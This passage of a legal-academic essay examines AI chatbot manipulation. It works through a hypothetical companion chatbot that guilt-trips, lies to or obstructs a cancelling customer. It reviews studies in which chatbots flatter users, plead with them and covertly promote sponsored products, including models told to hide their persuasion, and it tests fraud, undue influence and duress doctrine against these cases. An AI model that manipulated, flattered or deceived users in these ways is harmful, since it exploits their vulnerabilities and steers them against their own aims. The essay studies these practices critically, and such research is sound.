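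In the second case, a user who is nervous about a job interview asks the chatbot to flatter her. The praise gives her no real reason to feel confident, so it isn't persuasion under a strict definition. But she asked for it and knows it is flattery. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that someone who knows of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. If the chatbot then tells her that someone so talented deserves the premium plan, however, it is using the flattery for a purpose she never agreed to.

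The third user has told the chatbot that he wants to stop smoking. When he writes that he is about to buy a pack, it asks him to picture his daughter growing up without him. The appeal works through fear and guilt, as reply B does, but it serves his own goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman to keep her from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. Many people would approve, yet an honest method still seems like it would have been better if one was available. Susser and colleagues would ask whether the user understood what the chatbot was doing. They think that friends manipulate someone if they secretly plant articles about alcohol and weight gain in her news feed, even if she already agrees that she shouldn't drink.

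### What a list can cover

These cases support Dickinson's first premise for manipulation, but much less for deception and obstruction. A legislature could forbid false statements about what happens when a customer cancels. That rule would cover reply C however the chatbot phrased it, and a court could check the statement against the company's practice. A legislature could also deal with reply D by requiring cancellations to take effect as soon as the customer asks.

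Reply B is much harder to put on a list. A ban on chatbots claiming to be hurt would be easy to write, but a chatbot could evade it by telling the woman it will miss their evenings, or by asking how her mother's operation went. The ban would also catch a chatbot playing a jilted lover in a story the user had asked for. Whether B is fair depends on its purpose, what the woman assumes and what she has asked for, and a list of phrases can't account for any of these.

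Some philosophers doubt that anyone can define manipulation exactly. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it has typical features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, but that no fixed set of them is necessary and sufficient. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, so manipulation has no sharp boundary. Courts are used to weighing factors, but a company given a list of them may know no better than the drivers in Montana whether it is obeying the law.

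Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept of manipulation has a precise definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025 and argued that an approximate definition would be enough for the law if it identified the forms that government should regulate. Dickinson's premise leaves this middle course open, since a legislature could write the approximate definition and courts could refine it.

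In *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, a reply to Sunstein, Posner argues that common-law courts have always treated manipulation as a wrongful, indirect form of fraud. In his account, the manipulator either notices the victim's wrong assumption and fails to correct it, or expects her to draw a wrong conclusion and takes advantage of it. This describes the shoe recommendation very well. It fits reply B only if the woman is mistaken about something, such as the chatbot's feelings or the reason for its plea. If she understands everything and stays because she feels guilty, she has made no mistake that the law of fraud could address.

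### Intent in a system without a mind

If no definition settles a case, a court needs a test it can apply to the evidence. The traditional test is intent, but a chatbot has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues ask how an AI system might come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. Their paper, which reports no experiments, describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

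A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward that the system receives in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the features of the world that those decisions affect, and the reward. The system has an incentive to influence a feature if a path runs from its decision through that feature to the reward. For the companion chatbot, a path might run from a message to the user's guilt, then to a renewed subscription, and then to the reward. If the developer stopped rewarding renewals, this incentive would disappear. A system may not have learned to act on an incentive if its training was too short or its data too limited.

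Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to describe systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system intends a behavior if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about consciousness or moral status. The definition is meant to distinguish systematic manipulation from a manipulative message that appears by chance.

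They also discuss ways of measuring intent. Under one definition, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a system intended an action if, roughly, it performed the action, it could have done something else, and the action served its goals at least as well as any alternative according to its own model of the world. The last condition is difficult to check in a language model because its picture of the world is not written down where an expert witness could read it.

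Another approach is to run an experiment. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. An expert could, in principle, retrain the companion chatbot in a simulation where expressing hurt did not affect renewals. If the chatbot then stopped expressing hurt, that would be evidence that it had learned to do so to keep customers. Only the developer could easily run this test, so a plaintiff would need its cooperation or a court order.

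Reply B could have at least three origins. The company may have instructed the chatbot to plead with departing customers, which is intent in the ordinary sense. Training may have rewarded the chatbot for keeping subscribers, so that it learned to plead although no one decided that it should. In that case the company did not intend the pleading, but the chatbot may have intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Or the chatbot may be imitating breakup scenes in the novels it was trained on, with no reward for pleading and no plan. The woman reads the same message in each case, so a test of intent alone would make her claim depend on facts about training that she cannot see.

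Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety whatever the system's intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one option, which is to call an algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. The test would then depend on the company's conduct instead of the chatbot's state of mind, much as in negligence law. It would cover pleading that the chatbot learned from rewards, and probably imitation that the company noticed and did nothing about.

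The law does not always require intent. Manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be an offense in the United States, but not in Britain. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices do not require intent either, but Carroll and colleagues, citing Willis, note that courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes reading that word in line with Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent.

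### Concealment, effect, harm and the user's aims

People outside the company can judge concealment more easily than intent. Many researchers also define manipulation by concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But as Sunstein pointed out, it is hard to decide what must be disclosed. Few people know how their chatbot was trained, and a company could hardly explain the psychology behind every sentence. Carroll and colleagues find no general answer, and warn that asking users whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

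A court could avoid some of this by asking what an ordinary user would assume about why the chatbot said it was hurt. Courts already ask a similar question when they consider what would mislead a reasonable consumer. But the result could change as people learn how companion chatbots work. Once everyone knew that the pleading was meant to protect revenue, its purpose would no longer be concealed, though the pleading might work just as well on lonely people.

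A court might look instead at whether the reply changed the user's choice. The woman may not know whether it changed hers, but the company can compare how many customers stay after each reply. That comparison helps to establish that a design caused a loss, but not whether the reply persuaded customers fairly or manipulated them. Reply A might keep more customers than reply B simply because the discount is a good reason to stay.

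Harm is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The woman paid for another month, but she may have enjoyed it. Carroll and colleagues add that people's preferences change even without an AI system, and that judging which changes are bad is a matter of values. Sunstein objects to manipulation because it may leave people worse off and because it disrespects their autonomy. If only leaving people worse off counts as harm, a company may manipulate anyone who ends up satisfied. If disrespect also counts, every manipulation is harmful and the harm test adds nothing. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it.

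The last candidate is whether the system steered the user away from her own aims. It suits chatbots better than websites, because people often tell a chatbot what they want. It also explains why the appeal to the smoker seems acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users in advance what they want, such as how much time to spend on Facebook next month, and ask afterward whether they approve of how they have changed. They acknowledge that a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

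Taken literally, this test would prohibit reply A, because the woman has said she wants to cancel and the chatbot is trying to change her mind. But people must be free to hear reasons for changing their aims. A court could adapt the test by applying closer scrutiny when a customer has clearly stated an aim, requiring the company to justify anything beyond a truthful reminder of what the customer will lose. Reply A would then be lawful, C and D would be very hard to defend, and the company would have to explain why its chatbot had pleaded with her. The adapted test would help the man who asked about running shoes less, because he had no settled aim.

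## How chatbots steer their users and how strongly

A court judging a companion chatbot that pleads with a departing customer to stay would want to know how common such pleas are, whether they work, and how the chatbot came to make them. Researchers have begun to answer these questions, mostly since 2025. Some grade what chatbots write, and others test experimentally what people do after reading it. People may not act on a manipulative message, so a bad grade does not mean that anyone was steered.

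### What chatbots write

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark for dark patterns in chatbots, and it is already dated. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, and this one has 660 prompts in six categories. Brand bias means favoring the developer's own products, and user retention means posing as the user's friend. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and the benchmark counts even slight dishonesty meant to reinforce a user's views. Anthropomorphization means claiming to be a person or to have human feelings. Sneaking here means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the chatbot to summarize or rephrase. The sixth category, harmful generation, covers dangerous answers to dangerous requests and has little to do with steering.

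Kran and colleagues sent each prompt once to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies. On average, the judges found the dark pattern in 48% of replies, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern at 79%, and sycophancy the least common at 13%. The prompts were written to provoke the behavior, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. One of the judges, Google's Gemini, was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models. Grading replies also can't establish the paper's conclusion that developers "explicitly designed" some models to favor their own products, because a model might pick up the same preference from its training text.

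In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models in conversations of up to six exchanges. One language model plays the user, with private instructions to try to make the chatbot fail. In one scenario, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to choose, then mentions an enrollment deadline to add pressure. Another model, which doesn't see the private instructions, reads the finished conversation and judges whether a particular good or bad behavior occurred.

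ImpactBench covers 809 behaviors and 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, but avoided the undesirable behavior in only 53.1% of those that tested for one. They differed most in how often they avoided undesirable behavior, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. They avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of the relevant conversations, pet names in 13.3%, and inviting the user to keep talking in just 1.7%, or one conversation in 60. Because almost every conversation failed this last test, it may be counting ordinary courtesies, such as an offer of more help, along with pleading.

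The flattery result does not mean that sycophancy has risen sharply since *DarkBench*, because the two benchmarks define it differently and a simulated user who pushes for six exchanges is likely to elicit more of it than a single prompt. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that they ran stress tests, whose failure rates do not measure how often a behavior occurs in everyday use. Reviewers on the team thought the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled. Outside experts agreed with the model judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but considered the examples an adequate test of the behavior in only 20 of 33 assessments.

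In one transcript, a simulated user was torn between a stable but stagnant job and a better one that meant moving away from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra began by asking useful questions and offering a way to compare the two. The user grew frustrated with conditional advice and demanded a definite answer, and the chatbot replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user objected to the change, it admitted that it had been too certain. The chatbot steered the user on a serious matter, but the user had insisted on a definite answer, and no seller stood to gain.

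*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) is the study closest to the case of the customer who wants to cancel. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chats. They then tested six companion apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, which ended with a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

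PolyBuzz answered farewells manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did so, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues describe their material as "real farewells", though no human user was leaving. The replies did come from commercial products, with whatever instructions the companies had added. ImpactBench tested its models through developers' programming interfaces, mostly without such instructions.

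### What people do next

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then say goodbye and receive one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants who got a polite goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. Those who got a needy reply, in which the chatbot said it existed solely for the user and begged them not to leave, sent 0.93 messages and stayed 42 seconds.

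Replies that provoked curiosity were therefore much better at keeping people in the chat than needy replies were. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggest that curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so politely or softened their exit. Participants lost a minute or two, and nobody paid for anything. The experiment shows that manipulative replies can delay the end of a chat, but not that they can keep users from cancelling a subscription.

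In a follow-up, 1,137 people read one of the replies, attributed to a fictional app, and rated their reactions. They rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. The needy reply, and one in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm, made them more inclined to quit the app, warn others and think the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" reply had no detectable effect on any of these reactions. So the tactic that held people longest provoked the least resistance, much as Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found with mild dark patterns on websites.

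This is a problem for Hurwitz, who would leave borderline designs largely to the market, and for Dickinson, who expects customers to respond to mere annoyances by going elsewhere. It also weakens the premise that enough disputes will reach a ruling, because the people a tactic affects most may see no reason to complain. But the participants only imagined the situation, and a person who had lost money might react differently.

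In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied how chatbots steer users toward products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

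Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score below is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
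| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasize that users chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is more informative because only the instruction to persuade differs, and it still shows a rise of 34 percentage points. Replacing search with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. The choice of model also made no significant difference, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one developer's training. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect them to suit users better than the other books.

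It is less clear whether the participants were worse off. When offered a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, so many may not have cared much which book they got, and people might resist persuasion more when the stakes are higher, such as when choosing a mortgage.

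People also follow unsponsored advice from chatbots. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues with 6,474 participants. After 20 minutes with a chatbot, up to 79% followed its advice on health, careers or relationships, though Luettgau's team found that this did not improve their well-being. The result suggests how much influence a company would have if it slanted the advice, although following advice is not evidence of manipulation.

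### Noticing and resisting

The book experiment casts doubt on consumer law's common assumption that people who know about an influence can protect themselves from it. Only 22.3% of those who faced open persuasion without disclosure reported any bias. Even with an advance warning and a label on every promoted book, 55.5% chose a sponsored one, down from 61.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart, and the label may have had a modest effect that they could not detect. Even so, most of the chatbot's influence remained after disclosure.

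*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how people recognize dark patterns in conversations with chatbots. Its 34 participants saw eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and answered questions about their preferences and reactions. They readily objected when a chatbot pretended to have professional authority, pried into private matters or seemed to have a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or took them for ordinary chatbot behavior. Most resisted replies they recognized as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is small, and seeing the two replies together probably made the manipulative one easier to spot than it would be in real life.

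Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether software could help by building a cartoon dog that watches a conversation and barks when a separate model detects a dark pattern. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use ten dark patterns. In the Paris task, for instance, the chatbot praised one hotel at length and described the other in one plain sentence, although the favored hotel cost more and had lower ratings. One of the five groups got no help. Two groups learned about dark patterns beforehand, one of them with a writing exercise. The other two heard the dog bark during the conversation, and one of these had to write a reply to each warning before continuing.

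People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without help and 53.7% with a warning that they could dismiss. With that warning, the share who picked the worse hotel also fell from 50% to 13%. None of the other versions made a statistically significant difference, including the one that required a written reply. But people who got the dismissible warning were no better at recognizing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

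Every group received the dark patterns and no group talked to an honest chatbot, so the 71.7% figure doesn't measure how well the patterns worked. Some of the suggestions may have been worth following anyway. The dog also barked at some harmless messages, which may have made people wary of good advice. The compliance figures can't show whether this happened, because the researchers counted compliance only for steered decisions. The result is promising but tentative, since each group had 30 people and no real money was at stake.

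Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate abilities. Part of their evidence is that participants flagged claims of human experience more often than any other pattern, 14% of the time, but still followed 73.3% of the accompanying suggestions. However, the participants who flagged the claims could be different from those who followed the suggestions. They also cite better evidence from an experiment by Tobias Werner and colleagues, in which participants who correctly saw that a chatbot was steering them toward a product still frequently chose it. If that result holds up, it supports Klenk's argument that a tactic can manipulate someone who sees through it.

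### Training on approval

Shi and colleagues distinguish steering that a company intends from steering that is a byproduct of its design choices. Sycophancy is often a byproduct. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer typically collects several answers to the same question and asks people, or another model, which they prefer. The developer uses these preferences to train a scoring system, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher, and the chatbot learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

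A chatbot can steer its users even if nobody at the company wants it to. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after the chatbot began validating users' harmful or delusional statements. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. A developer that trains for warmth does not choose these errors, but after the first complaints it can no longer say that it did not know about them.

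### Optimizing for engagement

Companion apps earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when people stay longer. A company could therefore compare versions of its chatbot and release the one with the longest conversations, or reward long conversations in training. Either method could lead to pleas like reply B, even if the company chose only the goal of longer conversations.

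De Freitas and colleagues think commercial incentives probably explain the difference between Flourish and the other five apps, but they leave open whether the pleas came from the companies' instructions or from training, and whether designers knew about them. But Chai, which carries advertising, had the lowest rate of pleas among the five, while the rate for Replika, which had no ads, was more than twice as high. Character.ai offers millions of characters that its users create, so a possessive farewell there might reflect a personality written by another user.

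### Instructions and advertising

The clearest case of deliberate steering is a written instruction. The company that offers a chatbot to the public (the operator) can give the underlying model standing instructions that users do not see. Salvi and colleagues used such instructions to tell models to promote certain books. Without them, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way. Instructing the models to conceal the persuasion lowered both the detection score and the share of sponsored choices. In a real company, someone would have written these instructions, and a court could read them.

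The orders did not specify how to promote the sponsored books. The models praised those books, but they also added caveats and warnings to the others or described them so flatly that users had little reason to choose them. These tactics against the alternatives were better predictors of a user choosing a sponsored book than praise was. Occasionally the models made false claims about a sponsored book. An operator that ordered only "promote these titles" might therefore not expect its chatbot to discourage customers from choosing the rest of the catalog.

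Advertising gives operators a reason to write such orders. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots after calling it a "last resort", and Shi and colleagues mention a search service that tested sponsored follow-up questions. Selling advertising is a deliberate business decision, but it need not involve persuasion. A chatbot can show a paid product first and describe it neutrally, and in the book experiment doing so hardly changed what people chose.

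### Adapting to the individual

A chatbot can also fit its pitch to what a person has just told it. In the book experiment, the models tied their descriptions to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Conversations where this gap was larger were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. That is only a correlation, since a talkative reader may give the model more to work with and also be easier to persuade. The problem is that the models personalized selectively. Personalization itself is hard to object to, because a good bookseller also matches books to tastes.

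ImpactBench offers weaker evidence that chatbots adapt to age. Its simulated teenagers and adults faced matched scenarios, and the models avoided bad behavior slightly more often with the teenagers. But the models were also ten percentage points more likely to claim personal thoughts or feelings about a teenage user. That difference is about three conversations in 30, and the simulated users' messages also varied, so age may not be the cause.

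Chatbots inherently adapt to the user within a conversation, and nobody at the company approves each message. They adapt over months only if the company also decides to store what users say and feed it back to the model. The experiments on farewells, books and warnings each covered a single session, so they did not test what a companion chatbot could do with what someone had confided over a year.

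## Fraud, undue influence, duress and unconscionability applied to a chatbot

A customer steered by a company's chatbot can sue the company only if she has a cause of action, a recognized type of claim with set elements, and she must normally prove every element. The woman who wanted to cancel her companion chatbot has several possible causes of action, most of them much older than computers. Reply A, the truthful list of what she would lose, supports none of them. In reply B, the chatbot told her it would be hurt and kept her talking. In reply C, it falsely warned that the company would erase her saved chats that night. In reply D, it would not pass on her request until she answered twelve questions. Suppose that in each case she paid for another month. Dickinson's second premise, that existing doctrines already reach new techniques, is sound only if these doctrines give her a remedy whenever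 the company has wronged her.

### Fraud

Fraud is the natural claim for reply C. Section 9 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the common law that courts often follow, covers anyone who fraudulently makes a material misrepresentation to induce another person to act or refrain from acting. A lie that stops a customer from canceling can qualify. The victim can recover her economic loss if she justifiably relied on the statement. The speaker must know the statement is false or be reckless about its truth. One ruling in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*, a collection of cases for law students, extends fraud to recklessly stating something as fact without knowing whether it is true.

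Reply C is false, because the company keeps chats for a year. It is also material. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restatements, Contracts and Torts*, a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knew or should have known that this particular listener would. The second test suits chatbots well. Many people would not care about old chat logs, but if the woman has told the chatbot that she rereads hers every night, the company can hardly argue that they are immaterial to her. A court would still have to decide whether the company "knew" something that she told only the chatbot.

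She must also have been justified in believing the warning. *A Wrong Turn* (2018) argues that American courts in the mid-twentieth century turned this into a requirement of reasonable reliance, which exists nowhere else in the common-law world. A fraudster can now escape liability by persuading the court that a reasonable person would not have believed the lie. The article objects on moral grounds that the change protects people who exploit someone's gullibility or frailty. A court that required reasonable reliance might hold that the woman should have looked up the company's deletion policy, an approach that would leave the users who are easiest to fool with the weakest claims.

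Her loss is less obvious than it seems, because she received a month of service for her money. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) explains how the common law treated such cases. A painting contractor won public contracts in Pennsylvania by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a business that qualified as disadvantaged, but that business only passed invoices along for a small fee. The contractor and its manager argued that the state had lost nothing because the painting was satisfactory. The Court upheld their fraud convictions.

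The Court separated claims that require a financial loss from those that do not. Most courts historically let a deceived party rescind (undo) a contract without proving such a loss, and the crime of false pretenses did not require one either. In 1840 Maine's highest court upheld the conviction of a man who had falsely told a buyer that his horse was one called "the Charley", although he insisted that the horse he sold was just as good. But a person who sues for damages in the tort of deceit must show that the lie cost her money. The woman could therefore probably rescind a renewal that she agreed to because of reply C, but would find it harder to win damages. If she rescinded, a court might deduct something for the month of chatting.

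Reply C supports Dickinson's claim that "fraud is still fraud" whatever the technology, but Reply B does not. The only statement in Reply B that might be false is that the chatbot will be hurt, and most judges would probably find that an adult who knows she is talking to software cannot justifiably rely on its having feelings. Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky, in *The Place of Reliance in Fraud*, understand fraud as interference with a person's ability to make decisions free of misinformation. On their account, pressure without misinformation is not fraud, however effective it is.

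Reply D is not fraud either if she must answer the questions to cancel her plan. It becomes a misrepresentation if the chatbot implies that she must when she could cancel at once on a settings page.

### Careless falsehoods and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may be liable for a false statement it made carelessly, even if it did not intend to deceive. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

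In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim for negligent misrepresentation by an airline's chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

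*Moffatt* fits reply C closely. If the company took no reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate about deletion, the woman would not need to show that anyone meant to deceive her. The case is also an answer to the argument that she should have looked up the policy. It would not help her with reply B, or with reply D if the questions are compulsory, because neither gives her false information.

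*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is a weak precedent, however, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. In a message to other law professors, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier rulings about pre-programmed tools. The size of that step is unclear because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal inferred carelessness from the contradiction on the website and the airline's failure to explain it, so a company that produced records of careful testing might do better.

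The economic loss rule might be a further obstacle for an American customer. The California Supreme Court explained in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024) that people generally cannot recover in tort for purely financial harm caused by negligence. The rule is meant to keep tort law from displacing the terms people have agreed to. A party to a contract can still sue the other in tort for breaking a duty independent of the contract, if the breach caused a kind of harm that the parties did not reasonably contemplate when they made the contract. Deliberate fraud can meet this test, but a careless mistake about the handling of a subscriber's data may not, because the contract probably covers that subject.

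Whether she sues in tort or contract affects how much she can recover. For breach of contract, she would probably get back a month's fee. In tort, courts can sometimes compensate her for emotional distress, and they can award punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice.

### Undue influence

Undue influence is the doctrine closest to reply B, since it does not require a false statement. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. According to his complaint, the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment after he had been questioned and released on bail and had gone 40 hours without sleep. They said they wanted to help him, that he had no time to consult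 a lawyer, and that they would dismiss him and publicize the arrest if he didn't resign immediately. He resigned, a court dismissed the charges the next month, and the district refused to take him back.

The court held that these allegations, if true, would entitle him to rescind his resignation. It described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence requires that one person be unusually susceptible, perhaps only temporarily, and that the other apply excessive pressure. The court listed seven signs of such pressure, or "overpersuasion", and said that several usually appear together.

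| Sign of overpersuasion | The school officials | The companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | They came when he had not slept for 40 hours | It answers at any hour, but she chose when to write |
| Unusual place | They came to his apartment | She uses her phone, as she always does with this company |
| Insistence on finishing at once | They told him to resign immediately | Reply B does the opposite and prolongs the talk |
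| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | They warned of dismissal and publicity | Reply C sets a deadline of tonight; reply B does not |
| Several persuaders against one person | The superintendent and the principal both came | There is one chatbot, though it never tires |
| No outside advisers | He had no lawyer with him | She is probably alone |
| Claims that there is no time to consult an adviser | They said so | None of the replies does this |

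Reply B clearly shows only one of the seven signs, the lack of an adviser, and that is true of almost everything people buy on a phone. The list describes persuaders who need a signature before their target has time to think, but a subscription renews by itself, so the company gains if the customer delays her decision. The signs about time and place have also become less informative. In one of the court's examples, a real estate broker arrived with four other people at a landowner's house at one in the morning and got her to sign a commission agreement. A companion chatbot may well plead with a user at that hour, but only because she opened the app.

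The underlying test fits reply B better than the list does. The court was concerned with pressure that works on "mental, moral, or emotional weakness", and a chatbot in which someone has confided for a year has a detailed record of that person's weaknesses. In another of the court's examples, the relatives of a man who had been shot persuaded his pregnant widow to give up her share of his estate within days of the funeral. The judges inferred that the relatives chose the moment because she was weak, and remarked that the relatives could probably explain the timing if they had another reason for it. A court could reason similarly from a company's records. If they show that its chatbot pleads hardest with users who have just mentioned a death or a breakup, the company should have to explain why.

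The woman's loneliness may still not be enough to make her unusually susceptible, since most successful claims have involved people who were old, sick or senile. The court also warned that the doctrine does not let people undo purchases they merely regret. A woman who buys an unfashionable dress cannot return it on the ground that the saleswoman "used all her wiles", and a man who buys desert land because the seller promised another Palm Springs must keep it.

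A relationship of trust makes undue influence easier to argue, although the court did not consider one essential. It found no such relationship between Odorizzi and the district, partly because they were discussing how to end his employment, and people doing that are expected to look after their own interests. The chatbot's operator could make the same argument about a departing customer. The comparison is imperfect because reply B influences her partly by making the end of a subscription seem like the end of a friendship.

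Her months of attachment to the chatbot might not count either. In disputes over wills, the California Supreme Court has required pressure directed at the making of the will itself and strong enough to destroy the person's free agency. General influence, however strong, is not enough. *Odorizzi* applied a less demanding test to a contract, but a cautious judge might still consider only what the chatbot wrote after the woman said she wanted to cancel.

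Another problem is that rescission, the usual remedy, requires something to undo. Odorizzi could ask the court to undo a letter he had signed. If the chatbot persuades the woman to press "keep my plan", she can try to undo that agreement and recover the fee. But if she closes the app and lets the subscription run, she has agreed to nothing new, and there may be nothing to rescind.

### Duress and unconscionability

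Duress requires an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative but to agree. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a leading case from 1971, a supplier of radar parts threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more. Loral needed the parts for a Navy contract, found that no other approved supplier could deliver in time, and gave in. New York's highest court let Loral recover the extra money.

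A threat to do something lawful usually does not amount to duress. The California Court of Appeal rejected Odorizzi's claim of duress because the officials had a right, and even a duty, to begin proceedings against him. Reply B contains no threat, since the chatbot's supposed sadness is not something the company will do to the customer. Reply C sounds more like a threat. But if the company's terms allowed it to delete a former customer's chats, a truthful warning would be lawful, so the problem with reply C is that it is false.

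Reply D comes closest to duress, because continuing to charge someone who has asked to leave may be improper, but answering the questions is again a reasonable alternative. An ordinary breach of contract claim would serve her better. If the terms let her cancel by notifying the company, and the chatbot is part of the company's service, as the tribunal held in *Moffatt*, she arguably canceled when she told the chatbot she wanted to leave. The company would then owe her a refund of any later charges. The result depends on the terms and whether she accepted them when she signed up.

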